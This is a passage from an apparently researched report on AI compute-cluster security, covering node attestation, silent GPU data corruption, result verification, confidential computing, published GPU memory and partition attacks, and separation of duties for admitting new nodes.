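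The larger problem with wrong rejections is their effect on staff. In the earlier illustration, one node in 10,000 is bad and the checks catch nine out of ten bad nodes. For every 10,000 nodes, the operator would expect about 100 wrong rejections and 0.9 correct ones, so a rejected node has less than a 1% chance of being bad. Technicians who keep finding loose cables will be tempted to approve the next rejected node without looking closely. Repeating the test helps if the fault was temporary. Otherwise, they need different evidence, such as a comparison of the firmware with the manufacturer's copy.

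The same 1% false-alarm rate would be unworkable for repeated checks during training. If a job uses 1,000 nodes and the operator checks all of them once a day, the chance that all the good nodes pass is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. An operator that removed each rejected node immediately would interrupt the job almost every day. To keep the daily chance of a false alarm near 1%, the rate per node check would have to be about one in 100,000. The operator could instead check nodes between jobs, but nodes in a long training run would then go unchecked for weeks.

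### How a bad node can still pass

Attestation can fail if the verifier assumes that the machine it is connected to is the one that signed the report. A tampered node could forward the verifier's challenge to a clean machine and return that machine's signed report. The random number in the challenge wouldn't expose this, because the clean machine did sign a fresh report containing it. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between a report and the machine it describes.

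The public key in the report provides part of this link. The tampered node can't read a secret encrypted with that key, because the private key never leaves the clean machine. But this doesn't help if the operator responds to a good report by opening a network port instead of sending an encrypted secret. The operator should also require the node to use the same private key for its later connections and check that the chip belongs in that position in the rack. Oracle records network card identifiers at the factory, which serves a similar purpose.

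A node can also change after it passes verification. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this risk never disappears completely, and aim only to keep reports recent enough for their purpose. Even a recently signed report can be misleading, because the TPM's startup measurements date from the last restart. If an attacker takes over a running program, a report made an hour later will have a new random number and signature but the same measurements. Short-lived certificates limit how long a copied credential is useful, but they don't reveal this kind of change. Restarting the node between tenants removes malware that exists only in the server's memory, and the new measured boot may reveal changes to the files it loads.

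Outdated reference values can lead the verifier to make wrong decisions. If the list lacks a new firmware version, the verifier rejects nodes that have installed an important fix. If it still includes an old version with a known flaw, the verifier accepts nodes it should reject. Keeping the list current takes more work when every supplier publishes values in its own format. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows that a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in early 2026.

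Someone who steals signing keys can forge reports that pass every comparison. With the key from one security chip, a thief can imitate one machine. With the key that a maker uses to endorse its chips, a thief can invent any number of machines. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the factory is a weak point. Some makers generate a chip's key elsewhere and copy it in, so they have to protect the key in transit. Generating the key inside the chip avoids this, but the maker must still ensure that it is endorsing the right chip. An operator's own list of chips would stop invented machines, as long as the thief couldn't add to it. Apple's two-vendor rule adds protection because a thief would need keys from both vendors.

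Finally, a node can run exactly the approved software and still be vulnerable. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), a public record of a flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, says that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. The software didn't check file paths properly, which Apple fixed in release 5E290.3. According to Cyber Security News, the flaw was in the first ordinary program that runs when a node starts. A node with the earlier release would have passed attestation because its measurements matched software that Apple had approved.

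Apple publishes its software so that outside researchers can look for such flaws. SecurityWeek reports that Apple also gives them a test environment where they can run the node software and check the public log. Birkholz and colleagues are more cautious about openness because a list of firmware versions can help an attacker choose a target. Both positions are reasonable, since Apple wants strangers to be able to verify its promises, while an operator with a few large tenants could share the list privately with those tenants.

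Once someone finds a flaw in a version, the operator has to remove that version from its reference values and revoke the certificates of nodes that still run it. Doing this immediately could stop a training run on thousands of nodes, so the operator should decide in advance how serious a flaw must be to justify immediate action, and how long nodes may keep running the flawed version otherwise.

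## How can a node that computes wrong results be caught?

A node can pass attestation and still return wrong numbers, because attestation checks what a machine has loaded, not whether its chips calculate correctly. The usual cause is a faulty chip. An attacker who controls a node could also falsify results, which is much harder to catch.

### Chips that fail without an error

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error. Some chips are defective when made, and Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, warn that too many of them pass manufacturing tests. Others develop faults with use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Only 25% of the faults appeared during testing before deployment,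 while 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that months of heavy computation gradually change the electrical resistance of the circuits. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same on faulty and healthy GPUs.

These faults can appear only under very specific conditions. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a GPU that multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. In one calculation, the correct answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The researchers ran the same small training job on it 50 times, and only one run went wrong.

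### Measured rates

Lei and colleagues' checking system, also at ByteDance, found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the unplanned interruptions in the 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

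The two rates count different things. Meta's figure covers corruption that stopped the job, whereas only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure. Meta may have had other incidents that nobody noticed. ByteDance's rate also fell, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second, as engineers removed the bad GPUs.

Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, but this figure is harder to use because Meta gives no fleet size or time period. If the figure is right, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain about 100 faulty ones.

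### How one bad value spreads

Large training jobs usually run many copies of the model, called replicas, on different examples. Each replica calculates a gradient, a list of suggested changes to the model's weights. The replicas then average their gradients, and all of them apply the result.

Suppose four replicas calculate 2, 3, 2 and 1 for one weight. The average is 2. If a fault turns the 1 into 401, the average becomes 102, and all four replicas make the same wrong change. Their weights still match afterwards, so the operator has to compare the replicas' results before averaging to find the fault.

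Some faults produce "not a number", a special value for an undefined result. Any average that includes this value is also undefined, so a single instance can halt the whole job. Meta warns that smaller errors can do more harm, because training appears to progress and engineers may need weeks or months to notice the effects. Many developers cap the size of gradients, which limits extreme values such as 401 but not wrong values of a plausible size.

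*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured how faults affected training on 15 real nodes that had failed a cloud company's tests. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty node and a healthy one. The error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's true size. During training from scratch, the loss (the model's measured error) looked normal on every faulty node while the weights drifted away from the correct ones.

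Most models fine-tuned on faulty nodes did about as well as those from healthy nodes, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had come in a different order. But on one node the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question in a test wrong. Accidental corruption therefore seems to do little harm in most cases but occasionally ruins a model, and the loss curve is an unreliable way to detect it. Each model in this study ran on a single node, so the results don't show how averaging with healthy replicas would change the damage.

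### Telling a fault from sabotage

ByteDance engineers restarted one training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped at different points in at least six of the runs, while other runs went normally. The cause was a defective GPU, but a sabotaged machine could behave in much the same way, passing its diagnostics yet making irregular errors on certain inputs only.

The location of errors can help distinguish a hardware fault from tampered software. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single matrix unit on a GPU. The wrong values formed a regular pattern in the output, and other circuits in the same part of the chip did the same calculation correctly. All the faults they confirmed recurred on the same devices. Tampered software would be more likely to affect every machine that runs it, and errors that depended on the meaning of the training data would be hard to attribute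 to a faulty circuit. A mismatch alone doesn't prove a hardware fault or tampering, since the system that found these faults also caught an ordinary software bug.

None of these studies reports deliberate falsification, but before sending the GPU for repair, an operator should save the inputs that triggered the error and, as with a new delivery, a copy of the firmware.

### What the checks cost and miss

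| Check | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in (heavy use before service) | Hours or days of idle capacity | Faults that develop later |
| Known-answer test | Time out of service for each test | Faults that need other inputs |
| Periodic screening | Repeated interruptions, or a small constant load | Errors between two rounds |
| Duplicate computation | Up to twice the computing | Work outside the duplicated part |
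| Deterministic replay | Strict control of software, plus the repeated steps | Errors that nobody suspects |
| Comparison across replicas | Identical work on several machines | Errors that most replicas share |

The cloud company in Ma and colleagues' study combines burn-in with known answers. It runs stress tests and a small training job on each new node, then compares the output with stored results. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a node. Some of the 15 faulty nodes passed at first and failed only after customers had used them for training.

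Estimates of the share of faulty GPUs that vendors' own diagnostics catch vary widely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives 70%, Zheng and colleagues give 30%, and in Lei and colleagues' comparison the diagnostics caught two of eight faulty GPUs. Those eight had already passed strict screening, which had removed the GPUs with more easily detected faults. The 70% figure may hold for newly delivered GPUs, but repeating the same tests on GPUs that passed them would probably catch a smaller share.

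*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta runs the same work on the AMD GPUs in one server and compares their results by vote to find the one that differs from all the others. Used during burn-in, this check catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool. Repeating a test also helps catch intermittent faults. If a fault appears in one run out of 50, a single test misses it 98% of the time, and the operator needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

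Meta runs directed tests on the nodes in service across its fleet every 45 to 60 days, so a fault that begins at a random moment goes untested for three to four weeks on average. Shorter tests that run alongside normal work cover the fleet in days. Meta also uses a method called Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious patterns in software errors, and says it outperforms testing by 41%. When Zheng and colleagues tried this method on faulty GPUs, it caught only 17.5% of them.

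Repeating every calculation would double the computing needed for training, so researchers look for forms of duplication that need less. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one "shadow" replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. In a job with 100 replicas, this adds about 1% to the computing and checks each replica once every 100 steps. *SCOUT* (2026) describes a system that pauses training between steps to run the same layer of the model on several GPUs. The system varies the inputs because some faults appear only with particular values.

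A checksum takes even less computation. To check the product of two matrices A and B, the node adds up each row of the product. It then adds up each row of B and multiplies A by those sums, which should give the same totals. For example, if the first row of A is (1, 2) and the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8), the first row of the product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. Multiplying the first row of A by the row sums of B gives the same total, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the row adds up to 42 and the totals disagree.

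Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable on real faulty nodes. Lei and colleagues explain that training uses low-precision numbers, whose rounding errors can hide a fault. Their system calculates the checksum at higher precision and repeats the suspicious part of a calculation before raising an alarm. Training already computes some results twice to save memory, and the system also compares the two versions. With checksums on only a sample of the work, the system slowed training by 0.86%. Other methods later found one faulty GPU that the system had missed, in a part of the model it didn't cover.

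Deterministic replay helps engineers find a faulty GPU after a training run has gone wrong. GPUs normally add numbers in varying order, so rounding makes two correct runs differ slightly. ByteDance fixed the order throughout training to remove these differences, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. When the loss jumps, Zheng and colleagues' system returns to the last checkpoint, gives two halves of the cluster the same data and compares fingerprints of the results. Training resumes without the suspicious group within an hour, and engineers then find the exact GPU. The system has identified 40 faulty GPUs in a fleet of undisclosed size. The rarest fault showed up in one replay in 100 million.

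Voting and replay both need a healthy majority or at least one healthy reference. That assumption is reasonable for random defects, but a tampered software image could make every replica return the same wrong answer. Comparing results across different makes of chip would catch only large errors. Meta's training results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs agree to within 0.3% in loss, which is close enough for training but too loose to expose a small falsification.

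### Random recomputation

Known tests can catch a faulty chip, which makes mistakes whether or not anyone is checking, but an attacker who controls the node can answer those tests correctly and forge any checksum the node calculates itself. The operator therefore needs to recompute some of the node's real work on a machine it trusts. It should choose which steps to recompute at random and reveal the choice only after the node has handed in its results.

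Suppose that the operator recomputes a fraction f of steps and that a node falsifies k steps without knowing which ones the operator will check. The chance of catching at least one false step follows the same formula as the chance of finding a bad node in a sample from a delivery:

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the chance is about 95%.

| Falsified steps | Chance of detection if the operator checks 1% | Share to check for a 95% chance |
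|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Random checks are good at finding a node that cheats constantly to save work, or a chip that keeps failing. An attacker who needs only one false step has a 99% chance of escaping a 1% check, and the operator can't fix this without recomputing nearly everything. The formula assumes that recomputation always exposes a false step. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching a node that produces 300 false steps falls from 95% to 78%.

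It is unclear how much harm a few false steps could do. Averaging dilutes them, and most of the accidental errors in Ma and colleagues' study did little damage. The study offers only limited reassurance about attacks, because an attacker would choose errors for their effect. One sensible response is to check more heavily where a single error matters most, such as in the last steps of fine-tuning, when the model has little training left in which to recover.

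### Training with strangers' machines

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, had to assume from the start that node owners might cheat. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model with 32 billion parameters partly on GPUs that anyone could contribute. The contributors' machines only generated answers to mathematics and programming problems. A trusted cluster calculated the gradients and updated the model, so a contributor couldn't put a false gradient into the average. The contributors still did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster.

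Prime Intellect uses a method called TOPLOC to check that contributors used the right model. For every 32 tokens (short pieces of text) a node generates, it records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte proof. A trusted validator then runs the finished text through the model and compares its own values with the proof. Checking the text can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator can process all the tokens together, while the node must generate them one at a time.

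Different GPUs round differently, so TOPLOC accepts small deviations, even when rounding didn't cause them. In tests by its developers (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, *TOPLOC*, 2025), it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Making the proofs slows generation by about 1%.

TOPLOC doesn't show that a node chose its words fairly. A dishonest node could write the text with a small model and use the large one only to produce the proof. The validators therefore also check whether the words are as probable as they would be if the large model had chosen them, and whether the text stopped too early. A formula assigns the problems, so contributors can't pick easy ones. Prime Intellect penalises and expels a node that fails a check.

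The scoring seems to have a gap. Contributors' machines ran the programs the model wrote, and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues list require only that a reported score lies within set limits. A node that generated an answer as required but reported a wrong program as correct might pass, unless the trusted side scored the program again.

Penalties can make up for infrequent checks when the cheat wants money. If 1% of results are checked, a penalty of at least 99 times the gain from one false result removes the expected profit. Losing a deposit would not deter a saboteur who values the damage more than the deposit.

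A private operator can copy this division of labour by giving newly added nodes work that takes little computing to check, such as generating text, and keeping them away from gradient updates until they have a record of correct results. It can also recompute a larger share of their work in the first weeks. TOPLOC's speed advantage doesn't carry over to gradients, because checking a training step takes about as much computing as running it. But a private operator controls the hardware and software on its nodes, so it can require results to match to the last bit instead of allowing for rounding.

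## Can hardware protect tenants from each other and from the operator?

The operator controls the barriers between tenants, such as hypervisors and partition keys. These barriers can isolate tenants from each other, but an operator who wants to read a tenant's data can bypass them. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by keeping the keys to a tenant's data away from the operator's software.

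### Three parties with conflicting needs

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust dilemma that arises when, for example, a hospital runs a developer's language model on a neocloud's machines to summarise patient records. The hospital wants to hide its records from the other two, the developer wants to hide its weights, and the neocloud has to run code from both.

On an ordinary server, a neocloud administrator with enough rights can read everything in memory. Confidential computing lets the developer and the hospital block that access. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation, and the hospital sends its records only to that machine.

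This doesn't protect the hospital and the developer from each other, because the protected area is a whole virtual machine and programs inside it aren't protected from one another. If the developer's software copies the records and sends them out, memory encryption won't stop it, so the hospital needs someone it trusts to review that software. The neocloud gains the least, because it still needs ordinary isolation against tenants' code and can no longer scan a tenant's memory for malware.

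### How NVIDIA's version works

NVIDIA has published overviews of its GPU confidential computing but few technical details, and most of the software is closed source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the system works from patents, the open parts of the code and the traffic between the driver and an H100 GPU.

Recent AMD and Intel server CPUs can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory they encrypt with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. The GPU can't calculate with encrypted data, so the data has to be unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA uses a firewall to make most of that memory a protected region that the rest of the server can't access.

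The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations through which software configures the chip. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million possible positions. Turning protection on reduced the share that returned a nonzero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. NVIDIA hasn't documented what these remaining registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why they need to stay accessible.

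Data travels from the virtual machine to the GPU over a connection that the operator can watch. When the GPU starts, it agrees on a secret with the driver inside the virtual machine, and both sides use that secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The virtual machine encrypts the data and leaves it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it inside the protected region. Each message uses a new counter value, so an attacker can't resend an old message undetected.

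Tenants can rely on these protections only after the virtual machine has checked the GPU's attestation report. The report contains 64 measurements, and its signing key traces back to a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip.

Gu and colleagues identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What they found exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Set-up and resource management | Readable headers, which an attacker might change to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
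| Transfers through the control processor | The driver's own reads and writes | Timing that hints at the size of large transfers |
| Memory-fault reports | Program errors | A marker that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Some queue positions and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | Readable orders and unprotected completion signals |
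| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Training data, weights and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of the known gaps reveals the data itself. The scrubbing gap may matter most when a GPU passes to a new tenant, since a false completion signal could in principle make the driver treat memory as erased before it is. The bigger limitation, shown in the last row, is that training data and weights travel through CUDA, which the researchers could observe only from outside. They saw it collect encryption keys and call encryption functions, as it should, but they describe their account of the rest as speculation. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend protecting the exposed headers and signals as well.

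### When many accelerators work together

Gu and colleagues tested one GPU per virtual machine, but most large models need more than one. NVIDIA later gave the H100 generation a mode that assigns several GPUs to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, so someone able to tap those links could read or alter it. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too.

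Training across many nodes is harder because it normally relies on RDMA directly to and from GPU memory, which NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that data must instead go from the GPU to its server's processor, across to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU.

They didn't measure how much this slows training, but the slowdown could be severe. They recorded about 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted path between processor and GPU, while the backend network in Meta's cluster gives each GPU 100 gigabytes per second (800 gigabits). On a machine with both, traffic through the encrypted path could use only about a tenth of the network bandwidth.

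A standard in development would let GPUs and network cards join the protected area and exchange data directly. Linux added the first parts of this support in February 2026, but the NVIDIA driver release that Gu and colleagues checked still used staging buffers. For now, confidential computing is much better suited to models that fit in one server than to large training runs.

### What it costs in speed

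Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% of throughput |
| Answering requests, four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Answering requests, one GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
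| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 11% to 13% longer |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

The calculations run at almost full speed, so the loss comes from communication. In the unmodified software, the GPU had to wait after every step while the server read back the new token. The tuned version reads the token back in the background. An operator who turns on protection without changing the software could therefore conclude that protection reduces the machine's performance by a third.

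The overhead is also lower for longer answers. On eight GPUs, it was about 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers, because reading the prompt involves a burst of encrypted traffic between GPUs, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more work.

Software can't remove the slowdown in training in the same way. One model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds per training step instead of 13.95, roughly as if the server had lost one of its eight GPUs.

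Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have a commercial interest in reporting small losses. They also understate the loss for a common operation that combines results across GPUs, giving it as 10% when the speeds they list (156 and 185 gigabytes per second) differ by 16%. Still, they publish unfavorable results along with favorable ones, and comparing the same server with protection on and off is a sound method. They assumed that the protection works and did not test it.

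### A neighbour that can change memory

Rowhammer attacks can let one tenant of a shared GPU change data in another tenant's part of its memory. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows, and accessing one row very frequently can disturb the charges in the rows next to it. A program can then flip bits in memory it has no permission to access.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip memory bits this way on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Their attack assumes that two tenants take turns on the GPU and that error-correcting code (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair small errors. The researchers produced only eight flips, but a single one could cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model by 56% to 80%. In the worst case listed on the GPUHammer website,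 accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

One flip can do so much harm because it can change a weight's exponent, which sets the scale of the number. A 16-bit weight has five exponent bits. Flipping the highest of these in a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by 2^16, giving 32,768.

NVIDIA confirmed the problem and advised customers to turn on ECC, as reported in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC can slow this GPU by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory, so some users leave it off. *GPUBreach* (2026) then showed that attackers could do more than spoil models. Its attack, also with ECC off, altered the tables that determine which program may use which part of GPU memory. An attacker could use this to read or change other users' data and even take control of the whole system.

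ECC is no longer enough to protect these GPUs. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of bit flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte in the first attack to more than 114,000 with ECC off. The memory's ECC can repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two, but three can go undetected. With ECC on, the researchers caused an average of one unrepairable error an hour. Each error disables the GPU until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud.

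They also gained full system privileges with ECC on. This worked partly because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects an error it can't repair, so a program can still use the corrupted data. Stopping the program immediately would prevent that, but protecting against errors that ECC misses requires a stronger error-correcting code or better memory.

NVIDIA learned of this attack in April 2026 and asked the researchers to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to issue a security notice. The researchers also attacked three other models, with ECC off, on rented cloud GPUs. The provider didn't let customers turn ECC on, so they couldn't have followed NVIDIA's earlier advice.

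All the successful attacks were on GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The accelerators in large training clusters use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, which also uses HBM. That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in an older kind of HBM. Operators that rent out GDDR6 cards should avoid sharing one card between tenants who don't trust each other.

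### Partitions that leak

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one GPU into partitions with their own processing units and memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that on the GH200, which combines an Arm processor with a Hopper GPU, MIG doesn't provide the complete, hardware-enforced separation that NVIDIA advertises.

The GH200 automatically moves frequently used data from the processor's memory to the GPU's. It tracks use with 256 hardware counters, and driver software moves the data. All partitions share the counters and the driver. One tenant's activity therefore affects whether and how quickly another tenant's data moves, and the second tenant can measure this without special privileges.

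The researchers placed two tenants in separate containers, each with its own partition. They first built a covert channel, in which a program in one partition deliberately signals to a cooperating program in the other. It carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds, while sending the weights of a model with 32 billion 16-bit parameters would take almost two years.

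An attacker can use a side channel without an accomplice. By watching the delays, an attacker could tell with about 90% accuracy which of several language models another tenant was running. The attacker could also estimate, with an average error of 4.6, how many tokens the model had processed. The token test used 20 prompts on a small model that handled one request at a time, and the attacker already knew which model it was. The estimate would probably be much worse on a busy commercial service, which handles many requests together.

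NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection, and their tests support this. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since a spy learns what kind of work a neighbour is doing but not the contents of its prompts. But a covert channel that can carry keys is hard to reconcile with a promise of complete separation.

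The main fix is to give each partition its own counters and its own driver. Separate counters would require new hardware. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software provides separate drivers, but it doesn't support Arm machines and might not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues list four previously discovered leaks between MIG partitions, through channels such as shared address-translation hardware and memory faults. The memory-fault channel worked even between separate virtual GPUs. Operators should therefore use MIG to divide capacity among teams that trust each other, not as the only barrier between competitors.

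### When the attacker can touch the machine

An attacker can carry out Rowhammer and PAGE404 with only a program on the shared hardware, but TEE.fail requires someone to open the server. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic.

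Intel and AMD designed their systems on the assumption that this traffic would be useless to anyone without the key. But the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same output, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used these patterns to recover keys that sign attestation reports, which let them make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's system without breaking into the GPU, because a confidential GPU depends on the virtual machine beside it. Intel and AMD responded that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. An update can't easily fix the flaw, since the encryption is part of the processor.

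The GPU's own memory is harder to reach than the server's memory modules, which technicians routinely replace. In the accelerators that Gu and colleagues studied, the GPU memory sits inside the same package as the chip, and they note that opening the package to probe it would probably destroy the hardware.

The operator's technicians can attach a device to a server, as can the landlord's staff if they have access to the racks, but a remote rival tenant can't. Confidential computing is supposed to exclude those technicians and staff. It still offers real protection against a dishonest administrator who works remotely, or an outsider who has taken over the hypervisor. But a tenant that suspects the operator itself is relying on hardware the operator physically controls.

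An attacker could extract the key from a second-hand server and use it to sign a false report for a server in the cluster. Checking reports against a list of the cluster's own chips would detect this, but it wouldn't detect an operator that extracts the key from a listed machine. A tenant worried about that also needs physical protection, such as locked cages, cameras the operator doesn't control, and its own staff present at repairs.

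### One layer now, or a whole machine?

Some security specialists want AI companies to adopt confidential computing without waiting for it to mature. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures to improve AI security. The paper's disclosed conflicts of interest mostly concern other recommendations, such as security testing and audits. The ranking shows that these experts think the goal is important, but not that today's products achieve it. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights eighth, which suggests that they also see a need for stronger physical protection.

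The alternative is to give sensitive tenants whole machines, as leading AI labs already demand. This removes the neighbouring tenant that Rowhammer and PAGE404 depend on, leaves RDMA working, and doesn't require anyone to trust an undocumented security system. But the operator can still read everything and has to clean the machine properly between tenants.

Renting whole machines costs a lab that fills thousands of nodes almost nothing extra, but a small company that needs two GPUs and has to rent a server with eight pays four times as much. Well-tuned confidential computing would add a few per cent.

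Exclusive use of whole machines protects a tenant from other tenants, while confidential computing protects it from the operator, so a tenant should first decide which party it trusts less. Whole machines are the better choice for a large training run on a cluster whose operator the tenant trusts, especially while confidential computing blocks direct transfers between nodes. Confidential computing is worth using now for private prompts on someone else's servers, provided the tenant gets a whole GPU and the operator has tuned the software. A tenant with valuable weights and doubts about the operator should ask for both, and keep the weights out of any building where it can't control who opens the servers.

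## Who inside an organisation should authorise new capacity?

Technical checks show whether a node is in the expected condition, but someone has to decide what to do with the result. That person needs the authority to refuse a machine the company has already paid for. An organisation can lose this authority by treating new capacity as a single decision, because budget approval comes first and seems to settle the rest.

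### Four decisions

An organisation that adds capacity makes at least four decisions: to buy or rent machines, to connect them to particular networks (including any link to another site), to admit each node by giving it credentials, and to assign work to the node.

The decisions to buy a node, admit it to the cluster and assign it work each need different evidence. An operator often decides to buy before there is a node to inspect. Admission depends on the node's condition at the time. Assigning work depends on how much harm the node could do with particular data, so it may be good enough for public datasets but not for unreleased weights.

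The division of duties below is a proposal, not an existing standard.

| Decision | Requests | Approves | Executes | Audits | Can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or rent | Team that needs the computing | Budget holder and head of security | Purchasing staff | Internal auditors | Either approver, within the contract's terms |
| Connect | Data-centre operations | Network owner and a security engineer | Network engineers | Monitoring staff, who compare live links with the approved plan | Any network or security engineer on duty |
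| Admit | Deployment team | Automatic checks for approved designs, two people for exceptions | Certificate service | Staff with no access to the certificate service | Any security engineer on duty |
| Assign work | Owner of the job | Owner of the data or model | Scheduler | Security monitoring staff | Owner of the data or model, or the operator |

The proposal follows the common principle of separation of duties. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of NIST's catalogue of security controls, dividing duties makes it harder for someone to abuse their privileges without an accomplice. The catalogue also advises against having the same staff administer both access and audits.

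This rule is easy to break in a cluster. In Guo and Tomlinson's four-zone map, the management zone holds node configuration, network provisioning, identity management and auditing. An administrator with full rights across that zone could set up a node, admit it to the cluster and then edit the audit record. These functions need different administrators, even if they share a zone.

A small neocloud may not have enough staff to fill every cell of the table. *CC Separation of Duties*, state government guidance from the Missouri Office of Administration, lists provisioning, administration and IT security as examples of work for different people, so separating duties isn't limited to high-security organisations. If an operator can separate only some duties, the person who approves exceptions should not run the certificate service, and neither that person nor the service's administrators should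 control the log.

Revoking access should be easier than granting it, because removing a healthy node by mistake wastes some computing, while leaving a compromised one in place could expose a model. But letting one engineer revoke every certificate would also let that engineer stop a training run alone. An organisation might therefore let one engineer remove a single rack but require a second engineer for anything larger.

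### Whoever controls the certificates controls admission

In the joining procedure that Kubernetes documents, a new node starts with a file containing the address of the cluster's control server and a limited-use token, which works like a temporary password. The node logs in with the token, which only lets it request and collect a certificate. Software then approves the request and signs it using, according to OKD's *bootstrap certificates*, the documentation for a version of Kubernetes, a program called the controller manager. The node then uses the certificate to prove its identity to the cluster.

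Kubernetes' *TLS bootstrapping* explains that setting up certificates by hand made it hard to start or enlarge a cluster, so the project simplified the process. Kubernetes' *KEP-266*, a design proposal, adds that certificate requests "need to be auto approved" to keep administration manageable. This is reasonable, since nobody can read thousands of requests carefully. But it means that whoever wrote the approval rule made the decision in advance, and no person decides about an individual node at this point.

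Control over admission therefore belongs to the people who can create tokens, change the approval rule or use the signing key. Someone who can create tokens can admit any machine that satisfies the rule, and someone who can change the rule can loosen it to admit more machines. The signing key is the most powerful of the three, because its holder can issue a certificate to a machine that nobody bought or checked. If ten administrators can each use that key alone, any one of them can admit a machine, regardless of what the company's capacity committee has decided.

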